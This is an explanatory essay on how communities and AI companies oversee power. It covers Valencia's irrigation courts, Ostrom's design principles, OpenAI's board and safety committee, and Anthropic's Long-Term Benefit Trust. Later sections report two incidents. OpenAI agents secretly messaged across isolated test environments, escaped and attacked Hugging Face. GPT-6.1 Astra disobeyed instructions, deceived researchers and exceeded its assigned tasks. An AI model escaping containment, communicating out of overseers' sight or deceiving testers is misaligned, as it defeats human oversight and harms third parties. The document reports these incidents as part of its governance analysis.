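Farmers around the Spanish city of Valencia can watch one another directly, whereas most voters never see what commissioners and judges do. The farmers share the Turia, a river that often carries too little water for everyone, so each of them may lose water when a neighbour cheats. The historian Karl Wittfogel argued that large irrigation works in dry valleys tended to produce central bureaucracies and despotic rule. *Las huertas valencianas* (Peris-Albentosa, 2015) recounts how scholars who disagreed pointed to Valencia. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) gives the best-known account of how the farmers there manage. Ostrom, an American political scientist, later shared the Nobel prize in economics for her work on shared resources.

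### Canals, officers and the Thursday court

Eight main canals carry the Turia's water to farms that are mostly smaller than a hectare. *Continuidad y cambio en los espacios irrigados (huertas) de la Valencia medieval* (Guinot Rodríguez, 2024) traces organised irrigation in the region to Muslim rule. Today the landowners on each canal form a community with its own rules. Every two or three years they elect an executive committee and a chief officer, the syndic, who must own and farm land on the canal. The syndic hires ditch-riders to patrol the canal, settles disputes on the spot, imposes fines and decides the order of deliveries in a severe shortage.

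The syndics meet on Thursdays outside Valencia cathedral as the Tribunal de las Aguas, or Water Court. Farmers can bring complaints there against a neighbour, a ditch-rider or a syndic. No lawyers take part. The presiding officer questions everyone in public. The syndics then decide immediately under the rules of the canal concerned, but that canal's own syndic stays out of the decision. Afterwards they may hold a second meeting to coordinate the canals, for example when the river is low.

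*Encounters with the moral economy of water* (Trawick, Ortega Reig and Palau-Salvador, 2014) counted nine communities that use this court. A tenth, Moncada, has its own court and irrigates more than half of the land.

### Why watching costs so little

When water is scarce, it moves down each branch canal from farm to farm in a fixed order. When a farmer's turn comes, he or she opens a gate and takes as much water as the crops need, with no time limit, as long as none is wasted. A farmer who isn't ready when the water arrives waits for the next round, so people work close to their gates as their turn approaches. The farmer drawing water would like to continue and the next would like to start early, but each can easily see the other.

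The farmer waiting at the next gate is already there, so watching for water theft takes no extra effort, and that farmer may bear much of the loss if a theft occurs. A shareholder who monitors a company, by contrast, does all the work for a tiny share of the benefit.

Ostrom adds that watching is useful even when nobody is cheating, because most farmers are willing to obey the rules if others do, and watching shows them whether others are obeying. Rahman's monitor, by contrast, had no reason to watch a worker who always worked, so the employer had to arrange occasional offences for the monitor to find.

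Trawick and colleagues interviewed 113 farmers, officers and guards, and 94% of them thought theft was rare. More than 40% of the interviewees were current or former officers and guards, who have a reason to praise the system, so that figure alone proves little. But court records also suggest that theft was rare. Between 1945 and 2002, the Water Court punished an average of about 16 thefts a year, while farmers had more than 90,000 opportunities a year to steal.

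A severe drought that began in 2005 showed how much the fixed order matters. The communities had to halve their use of river water, and most did so by waiting two weeks between turns instead of one. Moncada also limited orange trees to one watering every 45 days, so the water no longer passed to every field in order. This made monitoring harder and shifted most of the work from the farmers to the guards. Even so, Trawick and colleagues found that Moncada's court dealt with only 16 complaints of theft in six drought years, compared with eight in six normal years.

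### What the medieval fines show

Ostrom's most detailed figures on cheating come from Castellón, a nearby town with a similar system, where books of fines survive for 1443 and 1486. Officers imposed 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Paid guards reported about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest, so farmers' reports supplemented the guards' work.

About 200 fines a year were for taking water illegally. Ostrom estimates that some 1,000 households each had about 25 chances a year to do so. That makes 25,000 chances, so the recorded theft rate was 0.8%. The books don't include undetected thefts. If guards and neighbours caught only one theft in four, the true rate was 3.2%, which is still low for farmers who might lose a crop by waiting. But the number of chances is a rough estimate, and the records cover only two years in one town.

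The accuser kept a third of each fine and the syndic kept the rest. This gave the syndic a reason to convict innocent people, much as the ruler in Myerson's model has a reason to convict honest governors and resell their posts. The temptation was probably small in Castellón, because a typical fine was at most a few pennies.

### Who disciplines the officers

Authority in Valencia runs in a circle. The syndic can dismiss a ditch-rider, and the farmers can vote out the syndic or complain to the Thursday court. Hurwicz's circle had a single guard at each point, but in Valencia many farmers watch the ditch-riders while they wait for water, so a ditch-rider who wanted to favour a friend would have to do it in front of everyone downstream.

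Other irrigation communities keep officers honest in different ways. Murcia, farther south, chooses the members of its water court each month by drawing names from two bowls, so nobody knows far in advance whom to bribe. Some communities in the Philippines compensate their officers with the use of land at the far end of the canal. The officers' own crops get water only if it reaches the end, so they have a reason to stop people upstream from taking too much.

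Historians have challenged the picture of Valencia's canals as peasant democracies. Only landowners could vote, and Peris-Albentosa notes that tenants came to farm more than three-quarters of the land. In Alzira, south of Valencia, rules of 1620 gave every owner of irrigated land a place in the assembly, but a few rich families controlled the offices. In 1767 King Charles III complained that town councillors had treated these offices as their own property for half a century. The councillors ordered unnecessary canal cleanings to collect more daily allowances. Neighbours could easily see an open gate, but they were evidently less able to stop officers from inventing work.

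The canals were also subject to the Crown. According to Peris-Albentosa, it had enough power to run them but left the work to landowners, because it mainly wanted to tax the harvest. People could appeal to the king's courts, and royal officials sometimes imposed rules that the irrigators had not accepted. He still thinks local autonomy was real and useful. *Not only peasants* (2017) goes further and denies that the communities were self-regulating before modern times. The history is therefore better evidence of how neighbours can watch one another than of how people manage without a higher authority.

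### Ostrom's design principles

Ostrom compared Valencia with other long-lived communities, including Swiss villages that share alpine pastures and Japanese villages that share forests. Their rules differed greatly, but she identified eight principles they had in common.

| Principle | How it works in Valencia |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Water rights belong to particular pieces of land |
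| Rules that suit local conditions | Farmers take turns unless water is plentiful |
| Users can change the rules | Landowners meet to revise them |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | Neighbours watch, and an elected syndic hires the guards |
| Penalties start low and can rise | Ordinary offences bring small fines |
| Disputes are quick and cheap to settle | The court meets every Thursday |
| Governments accept the users' right to organise | The state leaves most decisions to the canals |
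| Large systems have several levels | Canals run themselves and coordinate through their syndics |

She called the list speculative and did not claim that every principle was necessary. She had chosen these communities because they had lasted, but she later compared them with others that had failed.

Monitors who answer to the users can lose their jobs for being lazy or corrupt, and they often gain from being diligent. In some Japanese villages, for example, guards could demand cash and sake from people they caught breaking forest rules. The users also keep watch, so one guard's failure doesn't leave the resource unprotected.

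Penalties are low, even though a stolen turn of water could save a whole crop. Ostrom's explanation is that most offenders are ordinary members who have given in to an unusual temptation. A small fine shows them that the community is watching and does some damage to their reputation, while a heavy one might make them resentful and less willing to obey. People who keep offending face higher penalties, up to banishment in some villages.

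Some breaches are too dangerous for this approach. During a drought in the Japanese village of Shiwa, anyone who broke the dikes to get water could have caused great harm, and the guards were as tempted as everyone else. So all the men in the village patrolled together every night until the emergency ended.

When irrigators organise at several levels, small groups can handle the problems their members see, while larger groups manage shared resources. Neighbours on a branch canal can tell who has left a gate open, but they can't decide on their own how to divide the river. In the Philippines, nine irrigation groups maintain a dam together. They form seven work teams and give each team its own section to build, so the teams can see whether the others are doing their share. Each group still manages its own money.

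### Many centres of decision

A large system can have several levels without putting one body in charge of everything. Charles Tiebout, Robert Warren and Ostrom's husband, Vincent, had made this argument about American cities in their 1961 article *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*. Reformers thought the many separate governments around a big city were wasteful and wanted to merge them. The article called such metropolitan areas "polycentric", meaning that they had many formally independent centres of decision-making.

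Polycentric governance can work well if these centres compete, make contracts or cooperate. For example, small cities near Los Angeles bought services from the county instead of providing their own. According to the article, whether a particular system works is an empirical question, and central bodies can have a role in resolving conflicts. Independent governments may therefore still need a court whose rulings they all accept.

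### Talking and fining in the laboratory

Field studies can't easily separate the effect of penalties from the effect of people knowing and talking to one another. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested the two separately in experiments where groups of eight people repeatedly divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared pool. Each token in the safe investment earned 5, and each token in the pool earned 23 minus a quarter of the number of tokens the group had put there.

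The group could gain the most, 324 in total, by putting 36 tokens in the pool. Each token would then earn 14, which was 9 more than the safe return. But a player who added a token kept all that the token earned, while everyone shared the resulting fall in the return. In the Nash equilibrium, each player puts in eight tokens, 64 in all. Each token then earns only 7, and the total gain is 128, about 40% of the maximum.

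Some groups could talk, some could pay a fee to fine another player, and some could do both. These are the approximate results when each player had 25 tokens to invest.

| What the group could do | Share of possible gain | Share left after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
| Fine without talking | 37% | 9% |
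| Talk once and adopt their own system of fines | 93% | 90% |

Fines without discussion wiped out most of the gains they produced, partly because fined players sometimes took revenge. Talking helped a good deal even though nobody could enforce the promises. Groups that agreed on both a plan and a penalty did best, although groups willing to adopt fines may have been more cooperative to begin with.

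The experimenters also did some of the hardest work. Players who could fine one another saw what each of the others had invested, and the experimenters enforced the fines. Real communities have to obtain that information and collect the fines themselves.

### When villagers did not stop the theft

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) compared outside audits with monitoring by local people in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads. Engineers estimated what each road should have cost, and Olken counted the difference between their estimate and the official accounts as missing money. He raised the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% in some villages, and encouraged more villagers to help monitor the project in others.

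Audits that were certain to happen reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points, while wider participation by villagers had little effect on average. Participation reduced the amount missing from wages but not from materials, which made up three-quarters of spending.

Olken suggests that villagers left monitoring to one another. A labourer who is paid less than the accounts show has a personal reason to complain, but everyone who uses the road shares the loss from stolen gravel, and anyone who investigates may anger a powerful official. Missing gravel is also harder to notice than missing pay.

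Local officials could also influence who took part. Invitations to village meetings had almost no effect on corruption, according to J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such experiments. Anonymous comment forms helped only when schools distributed them, which kept the forms away from local officials.

The auditors came from outside the village and were assigned to check the accounts, so the audits didn't depend on villagers volunteering. Becker and Stigler's condition for honest officials helps explain why the certainty of an audit mattered. If audits always detect theft, an official with a 4% chance of being audited needs 25 times as much to lose, to stay honest, as one who is sure to be audited. The auditors themselves still need oversight, as Gujarat's regulator discovered.

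### When neighbours can guard one another

Mutual monitoring works best when people can see a breach during their ordinary work. Valencia's farmers can see an open gate, but Indonesian villagers couldn't easily tell how much gravel was missing from a road. It also helps if people expect to deal with one another for years, because a cheat then has a reputation to lose, though long acquaintance can make collusion easier.

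Members also need roughly similar power, or the strongest can ignore the others' penalties. Ostrom found no great differences in wealth or skill among the users in her long-lived cases. Valencia's landlords and tenants were less equal than she supposed, and the landlords kept control of the offices. Finally, each breach should do little enough harm that the community can recover and respond. A stolen turn of water is a small loss, so the community can issue a warning or a small fine afterwards.

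Suppose instead that one member of a group of AI laboratories and governments has a model powerful enough to overcome the rest, and that outsiders cannot inspect how it is used. The other members could neither detect a breach nor punish one. Small penalties that rise with each offence are useless if the first offence could be a seizure of power. The members may have worked together for years, but one that expects to need nobody's cooperation after seizing power has little reason to protect its reputation. Polycentric schemes for AI therefore have to make dangerous uses visible and stop them before they succeed. Shiwa's villagers managed this by patrolling their dikes all night, but the members of this group cannot watch how the model is used.

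## OpenAI's nonprofit board, 2023 to 2026

The founders of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, tried to create an internal check on its leaders by placing a charity's board above the business, with the power to dismiss the chief executive. The board dismissed him in November 2023. Within five days it had agreed to reinstate him, and most of the directors were due to leave.

### A board with no owner above it

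OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most work, benefits all of humanity. It had no shareholders who could vote out its directors, and the board chose its own new members.

The people a charity serves can't dismiss its directors, so the law assigns a public official to protect them. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets there, even if they are incorporated in another state, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI. Voters elect both officials, but the officials have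 many other duties and rarely see how a charity makes its daily decisions, so for most purposes OpenAI's board was the final authority.

When OpenAI needed more money than donors would give, it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment but that the nonprofit's directors controlled. Investors accepted a cap on their profits and could not vote for the directors. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) call directors in this position "agents without principals", because they can overrule the investors and answer only to themselves.

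### Five days in November 2023

The board had six members: chief executive Sam Altman, company president Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman at a meeting without Brockman. It said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and that this had made it harder for them to do their job. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but kept him as company president, and he resigned the same day.

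According to Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025), the board then made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. By Saturday, sources were telling reporters that the board wanted Altman and Brockman back because of pressure from investors and employees. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch.

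On Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and investor, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research laboratory there. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Murati, the board's first choice to replace Altman, also signed. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat, and Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, became chair.

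### Where the pressure came from

The employees had the most direct leverage over the board, because OpenAI could not build or run its models without them. An employee could have signed the letter out of conviction, self-interest or both. Many held a financial stake in the company, and Fried and Reiter count staff paid in shares among the people who push mission-minded directors towards profit. In the letter, the employees wrote that the directors lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI, and they rejected the argument that the company was moving too fast to be safe.

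The threat was believable because Microsoft, according to the letter, had promised a job to every OpenAI employee who wanted one. They could leave together and carry on much the same work there. The investors could not vote the directors out, but the company depended on the investors' money.

A made-up calculation shows how the same decision could look right on Friday and wrong on Monday. Suppose the directors rate OpenAI's value to its mission at 100 under a new chief executive, 60 under Altman, and 10 if the staff leave. If *q* is the chance that the staff leave, dismissing Altman is the better choice as long as

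100(1 − *q*) + 10*q* > 60

which holds while *q* is below about 44%. Once 96% of the employees had signed a letter threatening to go, and had somewhere to go to, the directors could hardly believe that it was.

In Hurwicz's terms, the board could win the legal game but not the true one. The employees behaved rather like the captains in Myerson's strong court, who can bring down a ruler by deserting together, but they used this power to support the chief executive against the board. Forethought's researchers see a leader's dependence on people who can refuse to cooperate as a protection against abuse, but at OpenAI the same dependence protected the leader.

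### Why the directors acted

Some early reports described a clash in which Altman and Brockman favoured commercial growth, while Sutskever and his allies put the nonprofit mission first. Fried and Reiter likewise think the directors acted at least partly because they believed the safety mission required it. According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company* (2026), an outside review concluded instead that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to Altman's dismissal. The board that replaced the directors who dismissed him had commissioned the review, so the review was not fully independent of the outcome.

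The two explanations overlap, because directors who work part-time learn about a laboratory mainly from its chief executive, and if they can't believe him, they can't judge whether its models are safe. Former directors repeated in court in 2026 that Altman had misled them, according to Gioino (2026) in *Harvard Law*. Even if they were right, they had not persuaded the employees, whose support they turned out to need.

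### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024, and she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed the company to keep the nonprofit in charge. A year later, both agreed not to object to a revised plan. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally required to consider a public mission alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business and held a 26% stake in it.

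The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares that carries the sole right to appoint the company's directors, so its control does not depend on the size of its stake. The foundation's board can give up that control by giving up the shares.

The foundation's stake provides money for its charitable work, but also gives it a financial reason not to delay a model. If a delay reduced the company's value by 10 billion dollars, the foundation would lose 2.6 billion. The attorneys general addressed this conflict by requiring the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not any shareholder's profits, when they make decisions about safety and security.

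The agreements also protect the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Under OpenAI's rules, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee can halt the release even if the model meets the company's risk thresholds. Both must therefore consent to any release that the committee reviews, as with the dangerous acts in the calculation about joint consent.

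| Commitment | Its limits |
|---|---|
| Only the foundation appoints the company's directors | Others can also remove them |
| Directors consider only the mission in safety decisions | OpenAI has not published what counts as a safety decision |
| The safety committee can halt a release | Its members are part-time directors |
| The committee's chair may attend all company board meetings | The chair has no vote there |
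| California gets 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control | Notice gives time to object but is not a veto |

The *November Update* by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had urged the attorneys general to block the restructuring, reports that others besides the foundation have the right to remove directors. The foundation would still appoint the replacements.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

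A second consent adds little safety if the same people give both. Taylor chairs the foundation's board and the company's. Until September 2026, every foundation director sat on both except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who leads the safety committee. The agreements bar the committee's chair from the company's board but entitle him to all the information its directors receive. This is a clear improvement on the committee's early membership, which included Altman, according to OpenAI's announcement that Kolter had joined.

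Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who serve on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The agreements require such directors to take yearly training on their duties, which the company's own chief compliance officer provides with outside lawyers. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, also run companies that are OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026).

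The agreements gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only on the foundation's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. Until 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. According to LAist, OpenAI had earlier named four members of the committee. If all four still serve, Christiano is the fifth, and directors who sit on both boards still hold three of the five votes.

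Christiano has the expertise to question what the company tells the committee, and the foundation describes him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. His critics worry that he could be captured even without a financial incentive. One critic, commenting on Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the critic, to act with too little integrity.

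### Ben & Jerry's and the harm guardians can do

Fried and Reiter argue that boards like OpenAI's can do too much as well as too little. Critics usually expect them to do too little, because investors, founders and staff all push for profit. But nobody can dismiss the board members or tie their pay to a goal as vague as benefiting humanity, so they may harm investors and set back their own mission at the same time, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

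Their main comparison is with the American ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought the brand in 2000, it agreed to a board whose independent directors chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Unilever kept control of operations and finance. The two sides settled their differences in private for about twenty years.

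In July 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the firm that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel, because they believed sales there conflicted with the mission. Boycotts and lawsuits followed. Several American states sold their Unilever investments, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, though the dispute may not have caused all of that fall. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli firm everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, the opposite of what the directors wanted. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025, and the new parent, Magnum, then cut back the board. Ben Cohen, a co-founder, accused Magnum of "actually dismantling it", as CFO Brew reported in *Magnum Ice Cream trims Ben and Jerry’s board* (2026).

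Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors put the investors' money at risk by dismissing Altman, but he stayed and nearly all the directors left. Prominent safety-minded researchers later left too, some to start competing companies. Fried told Gioino that the attempt to increase safety seems to have reduced it.

Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and Fried served as an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of them. Nobody knows how safe OpenAI would have been if the directors had done nothing, and some of the researchers might have left anyway. If the outside review was right about the directors' motives, they also did not dismiss Altman to change the company's approach to safety.

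The two cases also fit another explanation, that the guardians had too little control to carry out their decisions. Unilever ran Ben & Jerry's operations, and OpenAI's employees could leave. Fried and Reiter prefer an arrangement like Anthropic's, in which a large enough majority of investors can remove the guardians. That would protect investors from reckless guardians but further weaken cautious ones.

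Aprill thinks the 2025 terms protect the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. Not For Private Gain agrees that the safety committee's powers matter, but considers the safeguards weaker than those in OpenAI's original structure. Fried replies that the directors are "not really constrained any more" than they were in 2023. He worries about whether anyone can restrain the foundation itself, while Aprill's concern is its ability to restrain the company.

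Neither the attorneys general nor the foundation can stop employees from leaving for a rival. But the committee can now delay a single model, a milder measure than the old board's dismissal of a popular chief executive. A delay is less likely to cause a revolt, much as a small fine in Ostrom's irrigation communities causes less resentment than a heavy one.

### Delayed models and an attack nobody stopped

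In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He said the company had not pushed back. OpenAI has not said which models were involved or what worried the committee, so outsiders can't tell whether the delays prevented any serious harm.

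The committee's weakness became clearer in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out long tasks without supervision, escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI employees had noticed in May that agents in supposedly separate environments were exchanging messages. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The company did not realise that its own agents were responsible until about a week after the attack, once Hugging Face had made it public.

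The attack came from models that OpenAI was still testing, so a veto over releases would not have prevented it. The committee also oversees model development, so it had the authority to step in earlier, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the warning signs. The group found no public evidence that the foundation employed anyone to help the committee oversee the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". After the attack, OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation.

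### The shelved model and the dismissed researchers

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October. In internal tests the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, as reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026).

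As far as is known, OpenAI's own researchers and managers stopped this release. They gave up a product that was weeks from launch, which is good evidence that the company's internal standards can lead it to sacrifice something valuable, but not that the foundation could have forced the decision. The committee's veto would be properly tested if Altman wanted to release a model and the committee objected.

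In October the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" over sensitive information, and that they disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the complaint was about how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

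The case matters for the committee whoever is right, because its part-time members depend on employees like these to learn what is going wrong. The researchers said they feared that the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement. If the messages had that effect, the committee could hear less of what it needs to know even if it kept all its powers under the agreements.

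### California sues the foundation too

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI and the foundation that controls it. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable". He brought the case under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to ordinary businesses as well as charities.

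Bonta had a reason to be lenient. His agreement with OpenAI the year before had praised the thousands of jobs the company had created in California and required it to keep its headquarters there. He sued anyway, but he has had trouble finding out what happened. He accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, as Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*.

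A court has yet to rule on these allegations. Bonta can ask a judge to compel answers, which gives him more power than a committee that depends on the company's cooperation. But he took the company to court four months after the attack, and any order will come even later.

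## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

OpenAI's foundation and the company it controls have nearly the same directors. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried to keep its overseers further from the business by having a separate group of five people, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elect most of its directors. The trustees can't give orders to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but they choose most of the people who can dismiss him.

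### The design of 2023

Shareholders are normally the only people who can elect, remove or sue a company's directors, so directors have strong reasons to put shareholders' profits first. Anthropic gave this as its reason for creating the trust in 2023. As a public benefit corporation, it allowed its directors to consider everyone else's interests, but nobody could dismiss them for failing to do so, and the trust was meant to be a shareholder with that power. Anthropic expected the trustees to leave everyday business alone and concentrate on rare decisions with extreme consequences. They could, for example, make sure that the company's leaders had reasons to test new models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to release them.

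The trustees hold a special class of share, Class T, which at first let them elect one of Anthropic's five directors. Anthropic promised that they would elect a majority within four years. Trustees may have no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped Anthropic design the trust, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the short terms make trustees reassess one another often, and that trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive before choosing a new trustee.

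Trustees can request any information they reasonably need. Anthropic may refuse in some cases, such as when answering would expose customers' secrets or take clearly unreasonable effort. Trustees who suspected that a model was being secretly misused would therefore depend on the people they suspected to apply those exceptions fairly.

Most trusts have beneficiaries who can sue a trustee for betraying them. Anthropic's instead has a purpose, which it shares with the company, of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The trust agreement lets Anthropic, and groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, go to court to enforce that purpose. It does not give the same right to the people the trust exists to protect.

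### Five classes of share

Anthropic went public in November 2026, offering about 1.13 billion shares at 83 dollars each (Anthropic, 2026). The buyers received very little power. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of the prospectus from two days before trading began, sets out five classes of share.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
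|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | The remaining 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

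The trust's Class T shares let it elect four of the seven directors. The founders' Class F shares give them enough votes to decide who fills the other three seats and nearly everything else that shareholders vote on. If every Class A shareholder voted against them, the founders would still win by 50.1% to 49.9%.

The founders' votes don't depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Each has promised to give away 80% of their stake, and they could give away 98% without losing control of Class F, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. When the company filed its prospectus, each founder held about 240 million Class A shares, and their combined shares made up roughly a tenth of the company.

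### Who can change or end the trust

The 2023 design allowed the trust to be changed in three ways. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders. Until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board, they could also agree on one with the directors. After that, the trustees would have been negotiating with people they had chosen. A large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe", and the required majority was to rise as the company gained experience and its models became more powerful.

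The exact majority is hard to establish. An automated fact-check in Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* puts it at 85% of shareholders from November 2024, with a separate 75% test for the founders' voting stock. That is weak evidence, and it describes the company long before the listing. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous author loops (2026) reviewed the latest certificate of incorporation in October 2026 and found no clause that let shareholders override the trust. Converting Class T into ordinary shares required the trust's consent. The author concluded that any power to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published, so the 85% figure is a poor guide to the rules after the listing.

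Whatever the threshold for ending the trust, Class F probably changed who can reach it. If ending the trust still took 85% of general votes and Class F counted towards the total, investors could not end it without the founders' agreement, because Class A shares have only 49.9% of the votes in total. The founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes. Critics used to worry that Amazon and Google, which have invested heavily in Anthropic, could help vote to end the trust, but Lichtenberg lists both among the holders of the non-voting Class N. Fried and Reiter preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because investors could remove reckless guardians, but on these assumptions investors would now need the founders' help to do so.

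Employees also have a role. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a plan for employees' shares to break ties on some corporate issues. Under the structure adopted for the listing, the board can refer some of the trust's decisions about directors to an employee vote. If a referral requires an ordinary majority of a full board, at least one of the four directors elected by the trust would have to support it. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

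### Whether the trust has real power

A power can be useful even if others can override it. Congress can override an American president's veto, but most vetoes stand because two-thirds of both houses rarely agree to do so. Some critics suspect that Anthropic's trust is powerless because the people it should restrain can overrule it. But if the founders need the employees' support to overrule the trust, the trustees can still win whenever the employees side with them or refuse to take part.

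The strength of this protection depends on whether the employees judge for themselves. They work for the founders, and many probably own shares that would lose value if the trust delayed a profitable model. At OpenAI, nearly all the staff backed the chief executive against the board. If Anthropic's employees similarly sided with the founders, requiring their consent in addition to the founders' would add almost no safety.

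The trust also has few ways to act without replacing directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy under Anthropic's prospectus. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for executives to defer even to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can halt a single release. Anthropic's trustees can advise against one, but if the company ignores them, their next step is to remove directors in the middle of a dispute, which they may hesitate to do over anything less than an emergency.

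Other critics object to the secrecy. Shortly before the prospectus appeared, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as opaque and subject to undisclosed terms. The trust also seems to be party to an unpublished voting agreement. As loops pointed out, this agreement might require the trustees to appoint directors in certain ways, which would leave them less choice than the share structure suggests.

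The designers reply that an untested institution needs a way to correct its mistakes. Morley and colleagues describe the shareholders' override as protection against trustees who misuse their position. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it wanted to stop anyone from evading the trust when the stakes were high, but that a design like this is rarely right on the first attempt. The company called the trust an experiment and said it was not ready to recommend it to others.

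This is a good argument for having an override, since trustees whom nobody could overrule would have no overseer, but a weaker one for keeping the terms secret. A director deciding whether to obey the trustees or the chief executive will want to know which of them is likely to win. If nobody can tell how hard the trust is to overrule, directors may side with the chief executive, whom they see far more often, and the trust will have less influence than its formal powers suggest.

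### How independent the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviews. Frazier called the reliance on a handful of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could either help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Of the original five, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, was still a trustee when the company filed its prospectus. Another, Paul Christiano, now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Existing trustees, rather than the company, choose new ones, although the chief executive still has a right to comment on candidates.

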